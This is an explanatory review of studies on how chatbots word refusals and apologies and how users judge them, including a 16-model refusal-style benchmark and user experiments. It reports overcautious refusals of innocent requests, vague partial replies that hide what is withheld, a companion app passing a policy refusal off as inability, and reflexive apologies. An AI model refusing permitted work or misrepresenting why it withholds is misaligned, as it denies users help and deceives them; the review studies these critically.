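Each model received 200 harmful requests in 14 categories, ranging from defamation to violent crime. About two thirds came from SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests for testing models, and the rest from real conversations between users and chatbots. Another model, GPT-5.5, classified the replies. Two of the researchers had also classified 100 replies by hand. GPT-5.5 matched their labels on whether the model complied in 95 replies, and on the reason for refusing in 72 of the 77 refusals.

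The models complied fully or partially 21% of the time and refused in words 77% of the time. In most of the remaining cases, a safety filter blocked the request and the user would have seen no reply from the model.

Of the refusals in words, 70% were ethics-based, 23% were bare, 6% were policy-based and about 1% were capacity-based. These averages combine two quite different groups. GPT-4o and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, all from 2024, wrote more than two thirds of the bare refusals. Most of GPT-4o's were the identical sentence, "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request." Among the other 13 models, 84% of refusals were ethics-based. (Four of the 16 "models" are versions of another one on the list with extended reasoning switched on, which on average made little difference to style.)

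Ninety percent of the refusals were explicit, none contained a hedge, and only 3% began with an explanation. The three models from 2024 expressed a negative judgment of the request in 4% to 11% of their refusals, while the others did so in 55% to 91%. Of all refusals, 55% included an offer of other help and 39% provided some.

Li and colleagues conclude that the models maintain their own image as moral authorities at the expense of the user's face, or self-image, but they did not collect human refusals of the same 200 requests. Few people would hedge if a stranger asked how to paralyse someone with a knife, which was one of the requests, even though people do soften their refusals of ordinary favours. Most users seldom make such requests, and a model may well sound different when it refuses a borderline or innocent one.

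The wording also varied with the subject. Refusals about suicide and self-harm had the most empathy and the fewest negative judgments, but about 40% still contained one. Li and colleagues worry that these judgments could further distress people who already feel ashamed, and note that clinical guidance recommends a non-judgmental attitude. The concern is reasonable, but some of the judgments included in the 40% are fairly mild. In one example the researchers used to train their classifier, the judgment is calling self-harm "a destructive behavior", which criticises the act rather than the person. The figure also comes from only 15 of the 200 requests.

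Expressions of empathy could also backfire. They appeared in 23% of refusals about sex crimes and 8% of those about hate speech. When the user wanted to paralyse someone, Claude Sonnet 3.7 recommended a mental health professional in case the user was having "thoughts about harming others". Li and colleagues counted this as empathy but argue it implies the user is ill and could hurt as much as open criticism.

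They did not test whether it does. They studied only what the models wrote, so their figures describe the cues available to users and don't measure users' trust, shame or beliefs about a model's competence, benevolence or integrity.

### The decline of apologies

OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals. By early 2026 the rate had fallen to between 0% and 4%. The table covers five models from the two companies. The first column of figures shows shares of all 200 requests, and the others show shares of each model's refusals.

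| Model | Refused in words | Apologised | Judged the request negatively | Offered other help | Gave other help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 79% | 94% | 4% | 4% | 7% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 88% | 40% | 55% | 52% | 66% |
| GPT-5.3 (2026) | 88% | 4% | 61% | 85% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 (2025) | 85% | 40% | 88% | 76% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) | 80% | 0% | 78% | 56% | 35% |

Not every model showed this decline. Meta's Llama 3.1 models never apologised, even in 2024, and Qwen3-32B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, apologised in 61% of its refusals.

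The newer models apologized less, but they did not consistently refuse more or less often. Apologies fell by 90 percentage points between GPT-4o and GPT-5.3, while refusals rose by 9. Between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.6, apologies fell by 40 points and refusals fell by 5. A user could not have told from the drop in apologies alone whether a chatbot had become stricter or more lenient.

Stern wording was no better a guide to a model's conduct. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro condemned the request in 91% of its refusals, more than any other model, but it complied at least partially with 35% of the harmful requests. The smaller Llama model condemned the request in only 11% of its refusals and complied with 8% of requests. Compliance rates also capture only a small part of a model's conduct, because they don't show what it would do if the user rephrased the request or kept pushing.

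### Who decides the wording?

Each model's refusal style appears to be stable. Li and colleagues repeated the exercise in August 2026 with 13 of the models and 262 requests, nearly half of them new, and the rates of the features changed by only 3.4 percentage points on average. This suggests that the style comes from training rather than from the particular requests.

Developers may not have chosen every detail of the wording. Qwen3-8B apologised in 14% of its refusals, compared with 61% for the larger Qwen3-32B, and it is hard to see why a company would want that difference. Li and colleagues leave open whether the decline in apologies was deliberate or a side effect of training for something else.

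Some decisions about refusals are clearly deliberate, and OpenAI publishes many of its own in the *Model Spec*, which describes how its models should behave. The October 2025 edition gives instructions different levels of authority. Users and the developers who build apps on OpenAI's models cannot override the rules against the gravest harms, such as helping to create biological weapons, but they can override many of the defaults on style. For instance, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate overrides the guideline against swearing. By the same logic, two companies' assistants could follow the same rule in refusing a request for a biological weapon, even if one spoke like a pirate and the other like a bank clerk.

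OpenAI has also changed what a refusal should contain. According to its *Model Release Notes*, in September 2025 it "updated refusal style to safe completion", which it expected to make responses "more helpful and transparent" around safety limits. Li and colleagues describe a safe completion as a response that addresses the need behind a request but leaves out the harmful details. Someone who wanted a forged reference might get advice on applying for jobs without one. This is partly a change in conduct, because the user receives something different, although OpenAI described it as a change in style.

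The table of models shows some sign of this policy. GPT-4o gave other help in 7% of its refusals, while GPT-5, which OpenAI released shortly before that update, did so in 66%. GPT-5.3 did so in 39%, and more often offered help without providing it. Some of these differences may be classification error, because GPT-5.5's classifications matched the human labels for this feature only 83% of the time.

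In October 2025 OpenAI expanded its guidance on mental health with examples in which the model responds empathetically to people in distress, acknowledging their feelings without reinforcing harmful ideas. Frequent negative judgments would fit poorly with that aim. But the 40% rate for self-harm covers models from six developers, and several of those models are older than the guidance, so the rate can't show how well OpenAI's newer models follow the guidance.

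A year later the company took a less prescriptive approach. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on October 29, 2026, OpenAI explains that models need good judgment for situations their instructions don't explicitly address. It reorganised the document around five values: being faithful to what people intend, minimising harm, being honest and transparent, respecting human agency, and showing care. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the update also drops most of the style rules. The wording of a refusal presumably now depends more on how a model applies broad values and less on specific rules that users could look up. Users may not notice much difference, however, since Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

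Two of these values, honesty and care, are close to what users try to infer from a chatbot's manner. OpenAI says the Spec is partly a description of its models and partly a target, and doesn't claim that they already behave this way perfectly. The inclusion of these values therefore shows only that OpenAI is aiming for them.

Companies make many changes to a model's tone in routine product updates. In January 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality "more conversational" by changing its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. In March, it reduced "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing" in GPT-5.3 Instant in response to user feedback.

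Tone can even depend on the user's subscription. An October 2026 update listed in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* made GPT-6 more concise and less flattering on the Free and Go plans, but left the main GPT-6 model on the Plus and Pro plans unchanged. Users can also choose a style in ChatGPT's settings and adjust its warmth and use of emoji. Li and colleagues sent their requests through a programming interface, so their figures probably don't reflect these adjustments. They also didn't test GPT-6 or anything newer.

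Companies don't always announce changes in what their models refuse. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) tracked such changes by regularly asking GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and the Chinese model DeepSeek to repeat Wikipedia text on 421 social issues. Because the text stayed the same, the researchers could detect changes in behavior regardless of how the models worded their replies. Refusals were rare, ranging from 1.2% to 3.9% depending on the model, and GPT-5 refused less often than GPT-4.1 on almost every topic, as OpenAI had said it would.

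Some changes in what models refuse came without notice. GPT-4.1 refused substantially more text about Israel in August 2025, and GPT-5 began refusing text about medication abortion in early September. Dai and colleagues note that the first change coincided with concern over the war in Gaza, and the second with a Texas bill allowing lawsuits against people who mail abortion pills. They did not establish that either event was the cause, or that anyone at OpenAI had decided on the changes.

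## What do users conclude when an AI refuses?

A chatbot may turn down a request because it doesn't know the answer or because it won't help, and users could reasonably draw different conclusions from each. Admitting ignorance makes a chatbot look less competent, but it may also make it look honest. A moral refusal, where the chatbot declines because a request is harmful or against its rules, gives users more evidence of the values it presents. It can also imply that the user asked for something wrong.

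Users can easily confuse a chatbot's inability to answer with unwillingness to answer. Suppose someone asks how much of a painkiller they can safely take after drinking, and the chatbot replies, "I can't answer that." The user may decide that it lacks the facts, or that it suspects them of planning an overdose.

### Refusing to help on moral grounds

*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared five ways of responding to a possibly harmful request. The 480 participants, all in the United States, each asked four chatbots two prepared questions apiece and rated the replies, for a total of 3,840 pairs of questions and replies. The chatbots covered dangerous topics, offensive language, false information and privacy. GPT-4o had written all the replies in advance.

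The questions sounded harmless, and the researchers told participants what motive to imagine behind each one. Someone asking for classic jokes, for instance, might be compiling a coffee-table book or looking for material to offend particular groups. Some participants met chatbots that answered the well-meant questions in full and refused the ill-meant ones. The others met chatbots that did the reverse.

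The refusals took four forms. A direct refusal only declined, as in "I can't answer that." An explained refusal gave a reason, and a redirection declined but offered related information. Partial compliance gave general information but left out any detail the user could act on. Zheng and colleagues deliberately made the partial replies vague and didn't mention that anything was missing.

Participants rated each reply on seven-point scales. The question closest to moral character was "How appropriate was the chatbot's response from an ethical standpoint?" It came with a reminder to weigh helpfulness against possible harm, given the motive. The averages below are calculated from Zheng and colleagues' published regression coefficients.

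| Reply | Ethical appropriateness | Satisfaction | Transparency | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.96 | 5.52 | 5.35 | 2.30 |
| Partial compliance | 5.34 | 4.11 | 4.41 | 3.41 |
| Explained refusal | 4.51 | 2.84 | 4.25 | 4.61 |
| Redirection | 4.25 | 2.78 | 3.58 | 4.57 |
| Direct refusal | 3.60 | 2.07 | 2.72 | 5.15 |

Participants preferred a full answer over any kind of refusal. Partial compliance did less than half as much damage as direct refusal on every measure. For example, it raised frustration by 1.11 points compared with a full answer, while direct refusal raised it by 2.85.

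Participants rated explained refusals higher for ethical appropriateness (4.51, above the middle of the scale) than for satisfaction (2.84). People can evidently be annoyed by a refusal and still think it defensible. But participants were judging the ethics of a single reply, not of the system behind it. A user could find a refusal appropriate and attribute it to the company's lawyers, so these ratings don't measure perceived integrity.

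More troubling, participants rated the chatbot as slightly more open about its decisions on what to disclose when it partially complied (4.41) than when it explained a refusal (4.25), although it concealed that it was withholding something in the partial replies and admitted it in the explained refusals. Participants noticed that partial replies gave them less than full ones, but they may have taken this for a mediocre answer rather than a refusal. A chatbot could also give general information and say that it was leaving out the details. The experiment didn't include that version, so it can't show how much of the popularity of partial compliance depends on concealment.

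### Does the user's motive matter?

The form of the reply accounted for about 22% of the variation in ethical ratings, and the user's motive for only 0.04%. Zheng and colleagues conclude that developers should focus on wording refusals well rather than detecting bad intent. However, motive can matter substantially and still make no difference on average if it raises the ratings of some replies and lowers others. Combining the coefficients from the researchers' most detailed regression gives approximate ethical ratings for each case.

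| Reply | Harmless motive | Harmful motive |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 6.1 | 5.8 |
| Partial compliance | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Explained refusal | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| Redirection | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| Direct refusal | 3.1 | 4.1 |

When participants imagined a harmful motive, they rated a direct refusal about one point more appropriate and a full answer slightly less appropriate. They also rated all three open forms of refusal as more ethical when the motive was harmful, once the regression's separate term for whether the reply suited the motive is included. Zheng and colleagues leave out that term when they interpret the same regression as showing that people with harmful motives react worse to being refused.

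Participants with harmful motives rated full answers the most ethical. This is less worrying because most of the questions were innocuous. One was "How do vaccines work?", and the harmful motive was to write a speech claiming that they don't work. An accurate answer would give the speechwriter very little help, and refusing to explain vaccines would look absurd. The participants were also role-playing, so the experiment is better evidence about refusals of innocent-sounding questions than about refusals to help with forgery or violence.

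The best predictor of the ethical ratings was whether a reply matched participants' expectations about what the chatbot should share. Zheng and colleagues suggest that people's views of what a chatbot ought to do depend partly on what chatbots already do. That is plausible, but participants rated the ethics of a reply and its match with their expectations in the same short questionnaire, and someone pleased with a reply may well have rated it higher on both.

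The earlier paper *As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024) reported two studies, one on refusals of requests beyond a model's technical abilities and one on refusals of requests that its policies ruled out. Both studies compared brief denials with factual, diverting and opinionated ones. Participants found the brief denials the most frustrating and the least useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally appreciated the diverting ones.

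In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, offering related information worked no better than giving a reason. In both studies, participants responded worst to a bare refusal. Neither team asked participants whether they thought the system was honest or principled.

### Robots that decline dangerous orders

Refusal can raise trust when the danger is obvious. In *When Robots Say No* (Kuzmenko and Shvai, 2025), 54 people read ten short scenes in which someone gives a robot a risky order. In one, a supervisor tells it to carry a crate stacked above its rated capacity. The robot either obeyed, refused because someone could get hurt, or refused and offered a safer alternative, such as fetching a dolly. Participants rated their trust in the robot from 1 to 7. Obedience scored 2.84, the concerned refusal 6.11 and the refusal with an alternative 6.20.

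These differences are very large and run in the opposite direction to the chatbot results. One reason is that every order in the study was clearly unsafe, so the robot never turned down a sensible request. The robot also never gave a bare refusal, so the ratings can't separate the effect of refusing from the effect of refusing nicely. The participants were mostly young people in Ukraine, with an average age of 22.

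The trust may not have been moral, either. A robot that tries to lift more than it can carry is a hazard to everyone nearby, so participants could have trusted one that declined because it seemed competent, without thinking it principled. The researchers asked a single question about trust, along with questions about empathy, safety and blame, but didn't ask about integrity.

In *Tact in Noncompliance*, Jackson, Wen and Williams (2019) argue that when a robot refuses a request, the threat to the person's face should be proportional to the seriousness of what they asked for. "That would be wrong" is a sharp rebuke, which suits an order to hurt a bystander but would be excessive for a request to lie about who ate the last biscuit. A refusal can also be too mild. A robot that said "I'd rather not, if that's all right" when told to hurt someone might seem to regard violence as a matter of preference.

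In *What a Thing to Say!*, Mott, Fanganello and Williams (2024) start from the view that people expect robots to respond proportionately to unethical commands. Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2021) also treat the phrasing of a robot's refusal as important, apart from the decision to refuse.

Courtesy may not always be the best way to appear principled. A very gentle refusal might protect the user's feelings but make the system seem morally indifferent. A proportionate response also depends on judging the request correctly. Most newer models condemn the majority of the harmful requests they refuse, and that tone would insult a user whose innocent question the model had misunderstood.

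### Feeling judged

Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, surveyed 21 mental health professionals and 32 people who had used chatbots for mental health support, then interviewed ten of the professionals and six of the users. Survey participants rated the psychological impact of various refusals on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful. The average rating was 3.64 among users and 4.07 among professionals, both close to neutral.

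Reactions in the interviews were much less neutral. One user said they felt ashamed when a chatbot called a subject inappropriate, and that many people experience such refusals as "shaming and blaming us". Another was chatting about how alcohol affects people as they age when the chatbot told them to see a doctor. "You're infantilizing me by saying that," the user said, adding that anyone with a telephone already knows doctors exist. The user also began to worry about what the system would do with the conversation, because it no longer seemed to be on their side.

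A third user, who talked to ChatGPT about spiritual practice, asked it about ritual uses of a prayer. It replied, "I can't break curses for you," though the user hadn't asked it to. These users resented the refusal itself less than the implication that they were foolish or dangerous.

Others took refusal as a failure of loyalty, which is a judgment about benevolence. "You're my friend, you're supposed to talk to me about everything," one user said of a chatbot that refused to. Another knew that the refusal came from "the machine with safety protocols" but still felt "kind of betrayed" when the chatbot wouldn't help during an online argument. One of the professionals feared that a depressed person would conclude that "even the AI doesn't want to help me".

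Users disagreed about which kind of refusal was worse. Blunt ones felt impersonal, and one user called them "corporate". But the user who had felt shamed came to prefer them to soft refusals, in which the chatbot steers the conversation elsewhere. This user said that soft refusals might seem gentler to newcomers, but to regular users they were "camouflage" that made it hard to tell what was happening. This is a serious objection to the vague partial replies that participants liked in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, where each participant saw only one such reply and had no chance to recognise a pattern. People who meet the same evasions every week may come to see them as dishonest.

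Several of the users wanted refusals that blamed the system rather than the person. One praised the companion app Replika for saying that it was "still learning how to talk about this topic". This wording is kind and may do a lot to prevent shame, but it presents a moral refusal as a lack of ability. If the company has decided that its chatbot will not discuss the topic, saying so would be more honest.

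Tang and colleagues did not set out to measure how common these reactions are. Only 13 of the 32 users had met a refusal themselves while seeking support, and the survey's scenarios came from news stories and Reddit posts, where people tend to describe bad experiences. Reactions can also change over time. One user who had been angry when ChatGPT told him to seek help later said that it "did the right thing". Survey participants also rated the long-term impact of refusals higher than the immediate impact, at 4.07 against 3.49. Most of these experiments collect ratings seconds after a refusal, so they could miss such changes.

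The wording of refusals gives users some reason to feel lectured. In *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’*, Zappavigna (2025) examined how chatbots word their refusals of unsafe requests. The refusals tended to open with an apology and then raise the moral stakes. A user may receive both an apology and a reprimand in the same paragraph, and it isn't obvious which will make the stronger impression. Zappavigna analysed the wording rather than users' reactions to it.

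### Admitting ignorance

In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, people disliked refusals that came from a lack of knowledge, even though these should be less insulting because they don't suggest that the user did anything wrong. Each participant asked an AI system 18 factual questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. The researchers had prepared all of its answers in advance, half of them correct and half false. Depending on the group, the system refused none, two or four of the questions.

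Half the groups that received refusals saw only "I'm unable to answer that question" or a close variant. The others also saw a reason, either that the system couldn't find enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information. Participants rated their satisfaction with each reply on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Refusals out of 18 | Correct answers | False answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
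| None | 3.78 | 2.97 | – |
| Two, no reason | 3.75 | 2.98 | 1.23 |
| Two, with reason | 3.77 | 2.99 | 1.91 |
| Four, no reason | 3.75 | 3.03 | 1.24 |
| Four, with reason | 3.78 | 3.09 | 1.41 |

In every group, participants were more satisfied with a false answer than with a refusal. They rated false answers as less accurate than correct ones (about 3.1 versus 3.9), so they had not simply been fooled. But 3.1 is near the middle of the scale, so many participants probably weren't sure that a given answer was wrong, and preferred a doubtful answer to none. They also didn't need the information for anything, and someone about to take a pill on the system's advice might prefer a refusal.

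When refusals were rare, giving a reason raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91. When the system refused four times, the increase was only 0.18 points and could have been due to chance. A reason may sound like an excuse by the fourth time. Part of the benefit may also have come from participants learning which kind of refusal they had received, since "I'm unable to answer that question" could mean that the system lacked the information or that a rule barred it from answering. Even with a reason, a rare refusal was much less satisfying than a false answer.

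The overall evaluation of the system, the average of 13 favourable ratings described in the first section, did not differ significantly between the groups. Participants could dislike particular refusals without thinking less of the system, at least in a session of about 15 minutes.

Nahar and colleagues measured need for cognitive closure, a preference for definite answers over uncertainty, with statements such as "I don't like situations that are uncertain." People who scored high disliked individual refusals about as much as everyone else, although the researchers had expected them to be especially dissatisfied. But they rated the system that never refused 0.41 points higher overall than the systems that did. They were also somewhat worse at telling correct answers from false ones. They rated correct answers 0.72 points more accurate than false ones, compared with 0.93 points for people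 who scored low. The users who most appreciate a system that always answers may therefore be most at risk from its mistakes.

A system that said when it didn't know gained no credibility for the answers it did give. Participants rated correct answers 3.98 for accuracy when the system never refused and between 3.86 and 3.92 when it sometimes did, and none of these differences was significant. They also didn't think the refusing systems were more confident in their answers. Nahar and colleagues conclude that people don't automatically recognise caution as a sign of discernment.

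But in this experiment, every version of the system gave as many false answers as correct ones, however often it refused. If a real system refuses mainly when it would otherwise have been wrong, the answers it does give should be more accurate, and users who noticed this would have good reason to trust them more. Because the participants had no such pattern to notice, their ratings show only that people don't trust a system more just because it refuses. They don't show whether people would come to trust it more as they saw that its answers were accurate.

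### Is refusing "a sign of integrity"?

Nahar and colleagues also asked about integrity directly, in a questionnaire at the end of the session with nine statements about AI refusals in general. One was "I see it as a sign of integrity when AI systems refuse to answer", and the average response was 3.03 on a five-point scale, almost exactly the midpoint.

Participants were widely divided rather than mostly indifferent. Many saw refusal as a sign of integrity, and about as many disagreed. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely the answers varied, was 1.31, close to the 1.41 it would have been if equal numbers had chosen each of the five options.

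The researchers left this statement out of their final scale because including it would have made the scale less coherent. They wanted a single score for how negatively people viewed refusals, so they ran a factor analysis, as they had for the overall evaluation. It grouped six of the nine statements together, including "I find it frustrating when AI systems refuse to answer", with loadings of about .6 to .84. The statement about integrity had a loading of .16, which means that the factor those six shared accounted for less than 3% of the variation in the answers to it.

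The low loading means that whether someone finds refusals frustrating barely predicts whether they see integrity in them. In the overall evaluation, by contrast, "trustworthy" and "likable" moved together across the 13 ratings. The difference suggests that people can separate moral credit from annoyance when a question invites them to. It may also be a product of wording, since questionnaire items sometimes fall into separate groups because of how they are phrased, and the integrity statement was the only one of the seven favourable to refusals.

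Nahar and colleagues dropped two more statements, which had even lower loadings. One, about feeling reassured when an AI admits its limits, averaged 3.72. The other, that refusing is more ethical than risking false information, averaged 4.12. They marked all three discarded statements as reverse-coded, so the published averages may be reversed scores, which would indicate disagreement. Otherwise, participants approved of refusal in principle far more than they enjoyed it in practice. The integrity result is near the midpoint either way.

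All three statements followed a session in which the system admitted ignorance or, in one group, never refused. The answers therefore concern honesty about what a system knows. Someone who admires a chatbot for not guessing might not admire one that won't discuss alcohol.

### Principle, condescension or incapacity?

There is very little direct evidence on whether moral refusals make an AI seem principled. None of the experiments described here measured perceived integrity after a chatbot refused a user's own request on moral grounds. The closest is the moral dilemma experiment that Dolan describes. Its trust questionnaire covered integrity, but the chatbot gave its view of a dilemma rather than refusing a request.

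The evidence that users see refusals as principled is therefore indirect. People trusted robots that declined dangerous orders. They also rated open refusals as more ethical when the user meant harm. They would have had little reason to do so if they saw every refusal as a malfunction.

Some evidence also suggests that people find AI suited to upholding moral rules. In one study in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026), 302 participants considered AI either in a moral compliance role or making moral decisions. They were more willing to accept it for compliance. Thirty-five percent of those who considered compliance mentioned that AI has no ulterior motives, compared with 18% of those who considered decisions. Those who considered decisions more often said that moral situations are emotional and complex, and so need a human.

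If that preference extends to chatbots, users might accept a policy-based refusal, which is closer to compliance, more readily than an ethics-based one. But, like the user who heard a "corporate" voice in blunt refusals, they might also think about the company that wrote the rule and begin to suspect ulterior motives. Citing guidelines may then sound more like self-protection than principle. No study here compared how the two wordings affect perceived integrity.

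Users' frustration with refusals is much better documented than their sense of being condescended to. The evidence for condescension is more vivid, but it comes mainly from a handful of interviews with people who were often in distress. Research that Nahar and colleagues cite also found that users rate ethics-based refusals lower than ordinary answers, but they may do so because the refusal was preachy or simply because they didn't get what they wanted.

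As for incapacity, participants in Nahar and colleagues' experiment also rated the statement that refusing is "a sign of failure". The average was 2.99, almost the same as for "a sign of integrity", which suggests, from that one questionnaire, that people are as ready to see failure in a refusal as integrity.

Users who do credit a chatbot with principles may be relying on its stated reason, which may not be the real one. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, warned in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) that models' stated reasons for their output often sound confident but do not reliably explain their behaviour. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, including a reason raised the ethical ratings of refusals by almost a point, although participants could not check whether the reason was true.

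The most plausible explanation for the conflicting results is that people see principle in a refusal when they can see the harm it prevents. The overloaded crate was visibly dangerous, while the conversation about alcohol and ageing was not. But the people who admired the robots were also reading about an order somebody else had given, while the people who felt judged had made the request themselves. A refusal is easier to admire when the request was someone else's. Researchers could separate the two explanations by varying how obvious the harm is, showing each refusal to both the person who made the request and an onlooker, and asking each of them how honest and principled the system seems.

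## What do users take an AI's apology to mean?

An apology in a refusal mostly softens the refusal. When a chatbot apologises for a mistake, it admits that it was wrong, and users may well take the admission as a sign of honesty. Whether they are right to do so depends on what a machine's apology means.

### What an apology commits someone to

*Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025) summarises twelve features that the philosopher Nick Smith finds in the most serious apologies between people. They include explaining what happened, accepting responsibility for it, naming the principle that made it wrong, committing to not doing it again, and meaning what one says. Smith offers the list as an ideal to compare real apologies against, so an apology can lack some of these features and still be genuine.

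Suppose a colleague says, "I lost your file because I never backed it up. That was careless, and I've set up a backup now." This apology covers much of the list, while a bank's recorded apology for a phone wait covers almost none of it. Ashktorab and colleagues call the recording a rote apology and distinguish it from two more substantial kinds. An explanatory apology describes how the mistake happened, and an empathic one focuses on the harm and the speaker's regret.

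The commitment to change is the part of an apology most closely tied to integrity. Mayer and colleagues listed consistency between words and actions among the influences on perceived integrity, and others can find out if a coworker who promised to back up files doesn't do it.

### Can a chatbot apologise?

Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025), in *Chatbot apologies*, argue that a chatbot can't apologise. An apology is an act performed with words, like a judge's verdict, and they hold that it requires beliefs and intentions that a chatbot lacks. They cite two philosophers, Williams and Bayne, who think that language models probably have representations at least somewhat like beliefs. Magnus and colleagues reply that an apology also requires beliefs about oneself, and that a model doesn't acquire those by echoing other people's sentences containing the word "I".

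Accepting an apology also presupposes that the other party is accountable and can decide to change. Magnus and colleagues argue that even if a chatbot did better after apologising, the improvement wouldn't come from a change of heart. One of their reasons is that many chatbots forget a conversation once it closes. This reason is weaker than the rest, because some products could already remember past conversations when the paper was written.

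A more practical objection, which doesn't depend on any view about machine minds, is that chatbots tend to apologise when a user complains, whether or not the complaint is justified. In one of the paper's examples, a user opened a conversation with Microsoft's Copilot by saying that an earlier answer had been wrong and had cost them $130. Copilot replied that it was "really sorry to hear that" and wanted to help make things right, before finding out what the question had been. An apology that follows every complaint isn't a diagnostic cue, because users get it just as often when the system was right.

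For convenience, users could treat a chatbot's words as an apology, just as they treat its factual statements as testimony. Someone who takes "the museum shuts at five" as testimony can get to the museum on time without supposing that the chatbot believes anything. Magnus and colleagues point out that pretending an apology is sincere brings no such benefit, since it only adds to a fiction about the chatbot. They allow an exception for a more capable system. If it apologised more profusely for graver mistakes and declined to apologise when it had made none, users could learn something about its answers from its apologies.

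Ashktorab and colleagues, who include all three of these philosophers, avoid the dispute by studying strings of words that would count as apologies if a person said them sincerely. This is enough to examine how users react.

Kureha (2023), in *On the moral permissibility of robot apologies*, considers the objection that apologising robots could harm society by leading people to misplace responsibility. Ashktorab and colleagues' respondents showed little sign of doing so. On average, they rated chatbots 2.53 out of 7 for control over, and responsibility for, their own actions. In their comments, 39% described chatbots as mere code, and 31% pointed to the humans who build or use them. These were general opinions, though, and someone who has just received a heartfelt apology might answer differently.

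### Failures of competence and failures of integrity

Researchers who study trust repair distinguish failures of competence from failures of integrity. An accountant who misreads a tax rule fails in competence, and one who hides a client's money fails in integrity. *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004) found that an apology restored trust better than a denial after a competence failure, but a denial worked better after an integrity failure. Fuoli and colleagues (2017) report that experiments on trust between people have consistently shown this pattern.

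A likely reason is that people read the two admissions differently. Skilled accountants sometimes misread a rule, so admitting that mistake does little harm to their reputation, but honest accountants don't steal, so people take a confession of theft as proof of dishonesty.

The pattern is less clear for machines, since some robot studies have reproduced it and others have found the reverse. *Would You Trust Me Now?* (Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf, 2025), a laboratory study of robots, found that integrity failures damaged moral trust more than competence failures did, while competence failures affected trust in the robot's performance. Denial made people more uncomfortable than apology after either kind of failure.

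Users may see an AI's error as dishonesty, although *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* treats errors by algorithms as typically failures of competence. A student who invents a reference is cheating, but a language model can invent one through the same process that produces real ones. A user who doesn't know this may see a lie rather than a fault in the product. According to *Building and Repairing Trust in Chatbots*, incompetence in one area may also make a chatbot seem to have less integrity, even where the two are unrelated.

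In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025) measured this directly, with separate questions about ability, benevolence and integrity. Forty-four students, most of them Dutch, acted as scouts on two simulated military missions. They followed a partner who was supposed to detect explosives, which was a human soldier for half the students and a four-legged robot for the other half. On each mission an explosion went off just ahead, and the partner later explained why.

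On one mission the partner admitted an error: "My sensor was too weak to detect the explosive." On the other it defended recommending the quickest route, saying that they had been losing time. Both explanations acknowledged that the student had been in danger. The students rated their partner on scales from 1 to 5.

| Explanation | Belief about the partner | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
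|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Error | Benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Error | Integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Choice | Ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Choice | Benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Choice | Integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

Perceived integrity dropped by about a point after the explosion, before the students knew what had caused it. Admitting an error restored perceived integrity almost completely. Explaining a choice barely changed it and made the partner seem less benevolent than before.

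What the partner confessed to mattered more to the students than its frankness, since the partner that defended its choice was just as frank as the one that blamed its sensor. The students also had no way to inspect the sensor. A company that cared only about its robot's reputation would therefore benefit from describing deliberate trade-offs as technical faults, much as Replika presented a subject it wouldn't discuss as one it was still learning about.

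Kox and colleagues found no differences between the human and the robot, but with 22 students in each group they could have missed a moderate one. Neither explanation included the word "sorry", so the experiment shows the effect of admitting a fault without expressing regret.

### Which apology do people prefer?

Ashktorab and colleagues also tested expressions of regret. Their 162 participants read conversations in which a user called Alice caught a chatbot in a mistake. They then saw two apologies side by side, each followed by the same correction, and chose the one they preferred.

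When the chatbot got a reservation time wrong, its rote apology was just "I'm sorry." In the explanatory version, it added that it hadn't accounted for the time difference. In the empathic version, it acknowledged that the mix-up "might have caused some confusion and inconvenience".

| Type of error | What the chatbot did | Preferred apology |
|---|---|---|
| Factual error | Gave the wrong time for a reservation | Explanatory |
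| Bias | Suggested nursing or teaching to Alice, who liked problem solving | Empathic |
| Fabrication | Cited an article that doesn't exist | No clear preference |

About half the participants who chose an explanatory apology said they appreciated the explanation. The explanatory apology did worse in the bias case, where the chatbot attributed its assumption to stereotypes in its training data and some participants thought it was making excuses. Some participants found the empathic apology patronising or overdone, and a few thought the bias needed no apology at all.

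For the invented article, the explanatory apology ranked first, but none of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Ashktorab and colleagues suggest that participants may have been unsure whether the chatbot had made a slip or deceived the user, and an explanation that suits a slip would help little after a deception. Participants were also less willing to trust the chatbot's next answer after a fabrication or a biased suggestion than after a factual error. Alice was less cautious than the participants, accepting the replacement reference at once in every version although the previous one had been fictitious.

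The experiment measured preference, not perceived integrity. Participants' comments are more relevant to integrity, but they show how easily sincerity is confused with kindness. About a quarter of those who chose an empathic apology praised its style as "sincere and warm", which the researchers treated as a single category. Only 4.5% of those who chose an explanatory apology said it made the chatbot seem more trustworthy.

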